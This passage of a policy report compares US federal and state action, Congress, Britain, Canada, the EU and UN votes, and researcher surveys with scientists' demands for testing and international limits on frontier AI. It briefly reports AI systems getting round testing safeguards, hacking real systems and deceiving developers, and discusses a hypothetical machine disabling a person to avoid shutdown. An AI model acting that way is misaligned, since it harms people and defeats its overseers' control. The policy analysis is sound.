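| Build national capacity to test for cyberattack capabilities | Met | CAISI has agreements with five developers, and the NSA is responsible for classified tests | Tanner and colleagues, 11 August 2026 |
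| Test before release, and delay release if necessary, under legal rules | Rejected on paper, partly met in practice | The order rules out licensing, but Lutnick restricted two models anyway | White House, 2 June 2026; Axios, 12 June 2026 |
| Give defenders early access and check who uses the strongest models | Partly met | Trusted partners can get early access, but there are no public criteria for choosing them | Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026 |
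| Share threat information at home and across borders | Partly met | The order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, and agencies issue warnings with allies but not with China | White House, 2 June 2026; IOActive, 18 August 2026 |
| Limit risky biological capabilities and data to vetted users | Mostly unmet | The order's trusted-partner scheme covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities | White House, 2 June 2026 |
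| Test for biological misuse, with early access for the authorities | Partly met | CAISI's mandate covers biosecurity, but the June order gives officials no access on biological grounds | Lutnick's statement, 3 June 2025; White House, 2 June 2026 |
| Make DNA synthesis screening mandatory | Partly met as of mid-2025 | The administration backed enforcement, but only for recipients of federal research money | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
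| Fund defences against biological attacks | Partly met as of 2025 | Long-standing programmes continued, but the health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which are quick to adapt to new pathogens | Health department announcement, August 2025 |
| Coordinate with China | Not met by August 2026 | Washington worked mainly with allies, while Beijing promoted a separate international body | Tanner and colleagues, 11 August 2026 |

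Several verdicts are based on what Trump ordered agencies to do, which may differ from what the agencies did. The last verdict could also change, because the US and China opened talks on AI in the autumn.

The administration's speeches and orders point to a small gap between the scientists' statements and US policy on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and a large one on legal thresholds, loss of control and international commitments. The table matches this for cyberattacks and for commitments with China, but the gap on biological misuse is wider than the shared concern would suggest.

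The administration rejects legal thresholds but has been willing to hold back models without them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for federal rules, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may overstate it, as Anthropic and OpenAI are the two clear cases from June, but "unspecified criteria" seems fair. Scientists and officials disagree more about whether a government needs public rules to delay a model than about whether it should ever delay one.

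Loss of control isn't in the table because the London statement mentions it only as a later danger. Federal agencies give it little attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". An attack vector is something people use, so the description leaves out AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

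Officials may be doing more than they say. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials were working secretly with companies on safety measures. The unpublished framework could also include tests for loss of control. But the order that led to the framework mentions only cyber capabilities, and lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

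### State laws and the attempts to override them

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, a danger that federal policy mostly leaves out.

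New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By August, ARI counted three states with such laws.

These laws are binding, but weaker than the London demand for testing and delay. They make companies disclose what they do about risks, but don't require a government test before release. Stricter proposals failed. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and New York's legislators had to drop a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, across the states it studied, the most demanding bills failed and the ones closest to existing industry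 practice became law. So in the summer of 2026 the states had no power to hold back a model. The federal government was doing so, but without legal rules like the states'.

The federal government has tried several times to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding these laws broadly would require either an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

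Supporters of preemption say companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for one product. This is a reasonable worry, but the frontier laws in force so far are few and similar. Critics are more worried that Congress would remove the state rules and put little in their place. ARI suggests a compromise in which a company that meets a federal standard automatically satisfies any equivalent or weaker state rule, while states remain free to demand more.

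### What members of Congress have proposed

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption of state laws was so broad. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information until 2035. That extension would support one of the London demands.

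Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. A press release on Capitol Releases says the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill.

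According to *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House sent it to two committees on the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Support for binding rules on frontier AI therefore isn't confined to one party, though six sponsors in a chamber of 435 don't show that the bill would pass.

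Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If the bill passed, federal law would contain something close to the London demand on testing and delay, and a power defined by Congress would replace June's improvised controls. ARI's version of such a power would let senior officials halt a dangerous model at once, but the halt would end after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

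None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

### Whether the signatories are closer to the states and Congress

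The Western signatories are closer to California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act than to the White House on binding rules for companies. They also had some direct influence in California. Bengio, Hinton and Russell publicly supported SB 1047. After vetoing it, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Carnegie Endowment's president, who had signed the Venice statement that same month. The group's June 2025 report helped shape SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, signed the red lines call. This is the clearest case of "transfer" from the signatories to an American government, although a state one.

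The signatories may be closer to federal practice than to the state laws on cyber defence, and perhaps on willingness to hold back a dangerous model. California's SB 53 lets a state official fine a company for failing to publish its safety plans, but not delay a release because a model is too good at hacking.

US states can do little about international limits because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties. Congress matters more because the Senate has to approve treaties and is part of what Putnam called the domestic table. Obernolte, Trahan and their co-sponsors want rules for American companies, which might make it easier for the US government to promise other countries the same rules. But their bill covers domestic oversight, and supporting it doesn't commit them to any agreement with China.

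## International votes and signatures, and the policies of Britain, Canada and the EU

Other Western governments have moved closer to the scientists' position since 2025 than the United States has. In a text signed in September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, called for mandatory testing of the strongest AI models and suggested a new international body. These proposals are close to what the Shanghai signers wanted. But of Britain, Canada and the EU, only the EU has written much of this into law, and American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models.

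### How six governments acted

Unlike a professor, a prime minister has a mandate to sign a text on behalf of a country. But the signature may commit the country to very little, since none of the texts below is a treaty.

| Text or vote | US | Britain | Canada | France | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Took part | Commissioned it | Took part | Took part | Took part | Took part |
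| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution creating the AI panel, August 2025 | Let it pass | Let it pass | Let it pass | Welcomed it through the EU | Welcomed it (has no vote) | Supported it |
| Second International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to sign | Commissioned it | Took part | Took part | Took part | Took part |
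| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Did not oppose | Welcomed the panel | Welcomed the panel | Welcomed the panel (has no vote) | Voted in favour |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 (first signers) | Absent | Absent | Signed | Absent | Commission president signed | Absent |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Official lists differ | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Did not sign |

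China took part in everything up to February 2026, when the subjects were studying AI and spreading its benefits. It joined neither of the two appeals in the autumn, which were about controlling AI. China and Western governments other than the United States therefore did agree officially, but on the easier subjects. China's absence from the autumn appeals is hard to interpret because both came from small groups of mainly European leaders, who may not have invited it.

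The US has signed some international statements on AI despite refusing others. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington that favoured economic growth through AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same meeting, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined the related American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. The US also appears to have endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, a voluntary text general enough for China to accept as well.

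### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris summit statement of February 2025 was mild, and little of it resembled the scientists' demands. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, called for "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). They also wanted sustainable AI, and the summit set up an observatory for AI's energy use. The text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website includes "safe" in a long list of desirable qualities.

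Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate reason for refusing, but Torchio noted that the US delegation had objected to mentions of existential risk and the UN.

Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical substance on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The government also thought it didn't cover national security enough. Britain's refusal to sign was therefore not a vote against AI safety.

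Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with a new American president. The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would sign only initiatives that were "in the UK's national interest", which fits either explanation.

### The UN panel, with and without a vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual "global dialogue" on AI governance. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the "consensus" on the text. At the UN, a text can pass by consensus without every country being in favour, as long as none asks for a vote.

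The United Nations' official meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, contains no American comment on the AI resolution. The US could have objected by demanding a recorded vote, as it did at the same meeting on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that measure but let the AI panel go ahead.

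Their reasons are unknown. They may have thought the panel was harmless, or the US government may not have settled its position. Kratsios gave his Security Council speech against global governance a month later, and the US asked for a vote when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members in February 2026.

The United States lost the UN vote on creating a 40-member AI scientific panel by 117 to 2. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected to a Russian member of the panel, not to the panel itself. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

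The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", that the US would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection of members had not been transparent.

The first complaint fits the panel badly, because the panel writes an annual summary of evidence and can't dictate anything. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs even refused to make policy recommendations in their first report, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Lovelace's complaint makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since a scientific panel could supply the arguments for a regulator. Climate policy is an obvious precedent for an administration that distrusts both.

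Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese and two are American, so neither country is close to controlling it. The complaint about transparency is stronger than the one about foreign influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but outsiders can't tell from this why those 40 were chosen.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Britain's representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. That July, five researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's first report had not established its independence. Some others therefore shared the United States' doubts about the process, but almost no other country voted with it.

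Bengio, one of the best-known Western signatories, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The US government voted against the panel, while Canada, where Bengio works, joined an EU statement welcoming it. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio is not a Canadian delegate.

The 117 to 2 vote is also weaker evidence of support for AI safety than it looks. The organisers of the global dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building mostly means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, and China's representative asked the panel to make it a "core issue". Many of the 117 governments may have voted more to gain a say in how AI is governed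 than to support anything the scientists want.

The US still took part in the Geneva forum, which it had called an overreach five months earlier. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI and using it in ways that preserve liberty. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola of the European Commission, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

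### What backing the International AI Safety Report involved

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well existing safeguards work. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The nominees read a draft and gave "technical feedback only". The writers had full control of the content and took the feedback into account where they thought it appropriate. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

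A government could therefore back the report by nominating a panel member without accepting any limit on AI or agreeing with any finding. By doing so, it publicly associated itself with the report and expressed some confidence that this was a sensible way to establish the facts.

The US Commerce Department put its name to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. It came out in January 2025, the month Trump took office, so most of the American participation was under Biden. Bengio confirmed that the US commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The department did not respond when a journalist asked why.

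Officials may have disliked the report's contents. They may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, since the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The department had also just removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, and may not have wanted to endorse a report with the word in its title. Somebody who received the drafts commented on them, which is slight evidence against a blanket policy of ignoring such work, but none of these explanations can be ruled out.

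The reason is unknown, but the refusal is still informative because signing would have committed the government to so little. A government that won't sign a summary of the science, even with an explicit disclaimer, seems unlikely to accept an international ban based on that science. The exception would be a government that cares about hard security deals but has no patience for reports, and given its worries about cyberattacks, the administration may fit that description.

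American scientists and companies took part anyway. Russell was a senior adviser, as were Hinton, Yao and Zhang. All four founders of IDAIS worked on the report. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, who signed in Shanghai, reviewed it informally, and the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is probably the clearest case of the American signatories differing from their government, and it concerned a description of the risks rather than a proposal to limit AI.

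Bengio told Transformer, an AI news site, that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow some rules. He was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair. China and Britain both supported the report, but supporting it did not mean endorsing the agreement he wants.

### What leaders signed in the autumn of 2026

The September text comes much closer than the earlier texts to the scientists' demands. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first signers, including Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

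They ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

The Shanghai signers had asked for much the same things 14 months earlier. The main thing the leaders left out is the red lines, the types of AI that nobody should build. They also want only to "explore" the new institution, and they ask companies for mandatory testing, which is odd because only governments can make tests mandatory.

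The scientists seem to have had some influence here. The leaders mention warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that AI development could outpace efforts to manage its risks. They also mention recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. These cases are the kind of shock Haas had in mind, and it is hard to say whether the incidents or the scientists' warnings mattered more.

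Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also signed. The two IDAIS signers closest to being serving officials came from Singapore, and their government later endorsed several of the same ideas. One small country is weak evidence, but this is consistent with signatures from people inside government being more informative about government policy than signatures from professors.

Britain, France, the US and China were not among the first to sign the text. It remained open to other signers, so their absence in September does not show what they thought of it.

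France organised its own declaration seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November with around 50 participants, many by video, and several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the US did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

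It is unclear whether Britain signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the same six countries as Stanciuc, with a note that the list is open and changing. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The British Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister's part in the meeting but does not mention a signature. Britain may have joined late, or the Dutch list may include governments that only attended.

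The published texts differ too. In the Élysée and Dutch versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits "and verification". Canada had already called for verification in September, so this is more likely a difference between drafts than a Canadian objection.

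The Paris Call is more detailed than the September text but weaker in places. The signers name loss of control among the risks they want to address, which no major White House text of the previous two years had done. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training.

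Much of the rest of the declaration is qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The signers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a country with no such standards has nothing to enforce. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reports.

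LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio leads, is on the Canadian list as a civil society signer, so it and the Canadian government signed the same text on the same day. Russell and the Trump administration have done nothing similar.

### Britain: an active institute and no AI law

Days after the Paris summit of February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or free speech. The US made a similar change four months later, but the British institute's work changed less than its American counterpart's.

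The institute continued to support the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the report, and the institute houses its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, supplied the other half of the secretariat. Benjamin Prud'homme, who signed the IDAIS Shanghai statement, worked on the project for Mila, doing the same administrative job as British civil servants.

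British ministers have also become more outspoken. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. In the passage he read, the institute warned that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that nobody knew how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without people (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

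The signers of Pacing the Frontier had the same worry in July, as did the scientists who proposed a red line on self-improving AI in Beijing in 2024. In Britain, a government agency sent the warning to the prime minister, who read it out in public. American agencies may send similar letters, but the White House has not based its policy on them.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes its four aims: human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and steering the technology towards beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

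Britain has no dedicated AI law. Asked about one, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for comprehensive legislation in September. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. A cyber security bill already before Parliament would let ministers add some requirements, but Burnham accepted that it does not cover the wider problem.

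There is a case for seeking international agreement before legislating. Britain is a small part of the market for most AI companies, and a national rule might only persuade them to release their models elsewhere first. They would have less reason to do so if many countries adopted the same rule. But the plan also delays British law until other governments agree, which they may never do. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the US and China, so either could block the compact or weaken it until it is acceptable at home. Burnham himself said that safeguards might have to start before the 2027 summit.

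Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs support from Washington and Beijing. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) notes that Trump rejects the global rules Burnham is seeking. Burnham called for those rules in a UN speech in September and used the same speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the US, so he is trying to persuade an ally whose help he needs.

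Britain also depends on the US for access to AI models. Its institute tests American models, including those the White House wanted held back that same month. A British law could require companies to give the institute access as a condition of selling in Britain. Without one, the institute relies on the goodwill of American AI companies and the US government.

The UK government is also struggling to agree internally on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

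The signatories are much closer to the British government than to the White House on what the risks are and on the need for international talks, but hardly closer on binding rules for companies. California's SB 53 imposes more duties specifically on frontier developers than British law does.

### Canada: scientists with public money and a sympathetic government

Canada's government has funded the signatories' institutions for years. Its 2017 national AI strategy put public money into Mila and Toronto's Vector Institute, which Hinton helped found. In November 2024 the government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute with a budget of C$50 million over five years.

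Such funding shows that Ottawa values the scientists' work, but it does not make them government spokespeople. Most of the money was for building a Canadian AI industry, which even a government indifferent to catastrophic risk could want.

Canada's official signatures are better evidence. Canada signed the 2025 Paris statement and both of the autumn 2026 texts, nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and welcomed the UN panel. Of the six governments in the table, only Canada clearly signed or supported all seven items, if letting the UN resolution pass by consensus counts as support.

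Canada's AI institute has continued to work with Britain's. In October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership under which the institutes will share information about the risks of frontier AI, consider exchanging staff and running joint evaluations, and collaborate on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership is limited to assessment and gives neither institute the power to stop a release.

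Canada's record on binding rules is poorer. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued before a change of prime minister. In September 2026, Carney supported mandatory testing, which suggests that the idea survived, but he did so in an appeal that he could sign without Parliament's approval.

I would expect a Canadian signature on a scientists' statement to have some predictive value for Canadian foreign policy, and less for Canadian law.

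### The EU: binding rules, some of them delayed

Since August 2025 the EU's comprehensive AI law, the AI Act of 2024, has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risks and is subject to these duties. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules and can order a dangerous model off the market.

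This is the nearest thing in the West to the London signers' "legal compact", but computing power is only a rough guide to the cyber capabilities on which they wanted to base thresholds. Under the AI Act, developers also mostly arrange their own evaluations and don't need approval before they release a model.

Bengio was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. The Commission had asked the experts to draft the code but did not give them the authority to decide on it. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to them either way.

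Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed the act's "high-risk" obligations by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned. The postponed obligations mainly cover sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The delay therefore has little effect on the rules that matter most to the scientists, those for frontier models.

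Still, the delay suggests that European policy may not be firm. Companies and several governments had complained that the act would hold Europe back, and lawmakers gave them more time. They could later make the same complaint about the frontier rules, especially if European developers begin to train models above the threshold.

For now, EU policy is closer to the signatories' position than British, Canadian or US policy is. The EU is the only one of the four where support for studying the risks has led to general, binding duties for frontier developers. Those duties fall short of the red lines. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not systems that can copy or improve themselves. It also cannot stop an American or Chinese company from building a model that it never offers in Europe.

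## Surveys: whether the signatories speak for their profession or their public

The Western signatories seem closer to the American public than to most AI researchers on how fast AI should develop and how much to fear it. Most researchers in published surveys think a catastrophe is possible, but few call it their main worry, and they disagree about whether AI should slow down. Large majorities of Americans want more caution. Surveys provide much less evidence about international limits, the signatories' most ambitious demand. Pollsters have hardly asked researchers about them, and American voters split almost evenly on whether to coordinate with other countries at all.

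Surveys can show descriptive representation, but they can't give anyone a mandate.

### What AI researchers think of the risks

The best-known survey of the field dates from autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The median answer to one question, on how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, was 5 percent.

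A different group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so respondents probably didn't have firm estimates in mind. Their answers suggest that most of them took the possibility seriously, but they are a poor guide to whether the chance is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

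Only 15 percent of those invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers were.

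In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a more open question to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent.

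They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The survey question can't quite show that, because researchers were asked for only one worry. A researcher could think there was a 5 percent chance of extinction and still name misinformation, which is already happening, so the two surveys are compatible. But answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety in general or human disempowerment add up to at most 12 percent. Hinton and Bengio are unusual among AI researchers in giving these dangers so much attention.

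The London signers of April 2026 wrote about a more widely shared worry, criminals and lone attackers. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The London team's survey has its own weaknesses. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and the questions were only in English. Because 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the results may not reflect the views of staff at the companies building frontier AI.

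Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the US for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It drew them from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the study, reports that 20 percent of the experts thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans and 46 percent thought it unlikely. "Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Pew had no reliable figures on the whole profession to adjust its sample, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

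All three surveys ended by October 2024, so they can't show whether the hacking abilities of the 2026 models changed anyone's mind.

Some signatories might reply that many of their colleagues have not studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, gives this some support. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned, but this may be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

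Selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 extinction question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' figure. The main reason is probably that worried people go to talks about AI catastrophe, although the wording also differed slightly and more than two years had passed. Scientists who accept invitations to IDAIS are likely to be self-selected in the same way.

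### Researchers' support for what the statements demand

Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't commit a researcher to any particular remedy. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. People in that group could reasonably want AI development to speed up, slow down or continue at its current pace.

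In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current speed. A scientist who signs a call to slow AI down therefore speaks for a large minority of the profession, at least as of 2023.

Safety research had much more support, with 70 percent wanting society to give it a higher priority than it had then. This matches the least controversial part of the Shanghai statement, its call for safer designs. Respondents were not asked what to cut in exchange, which made a higher priority easy to support.

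Of the experts Pew surveyed, 56 percent worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew asked them before the 2024 election, when the federal government had few binding rules for AI. Some may also have wanted rules on privacy or bias, which would not help the red lines campaign.

Researchers may disagree with some of the London demands. Most respondents in the University College London survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term. The London signers want developers to check the identity of people who use the most capable models, which is impossible once anyone can download the models.

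There is hardly any survey evidence on support for red lines, verification or an international body. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying American and Chinese AI experts on the risks and the best ways to address them. The paper favours work towards an agreement but predicts that such a survey would produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". If that prediction is right, the agreement reached in Shanghai reflects who attended much more than what AI experts in the two countries think.

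### LeCun's objection to extinction warnings

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. He disagrees with them about AI's dangers and has long dismissed warnings of human extinction.

He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and can't really plan, so making them bigger will never produce human-level intelligence. Many researchers shared at least his conclusion. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

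LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have only the drives engineers gave it. In his view, engineers could build in limits and improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines. He adds that strict rules based on imaginary dangers would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

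Russell answered the point about domination in an online debate with LeCun in 2019. He described a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off, disabling that person first improves its chance of fetching the coffee. The machine needs only a goal and a way to remove an obstacle, not a desire for power. LeCun replied that designers would give such a machine other goals too, including not harming people.

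They therefore disagree mostly about whether engineers can specify those other goals well enough and correct mistakes in time. The Shanghai signers would point to AI systems that already deceive their developers. This deception is evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour, but not that better designs are impossible.

LeCun's argument about language models has become harder to defend as those models and the AI agents built on them have improved. Bengio has also argued that a distant danger is no reason to wait, since safety methods and treaties may take many years too. The London statement doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, because a criminal can use an AI system to attack a hospital even if the system has no goals of its own.

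### Narayanan and AI as a normal technology

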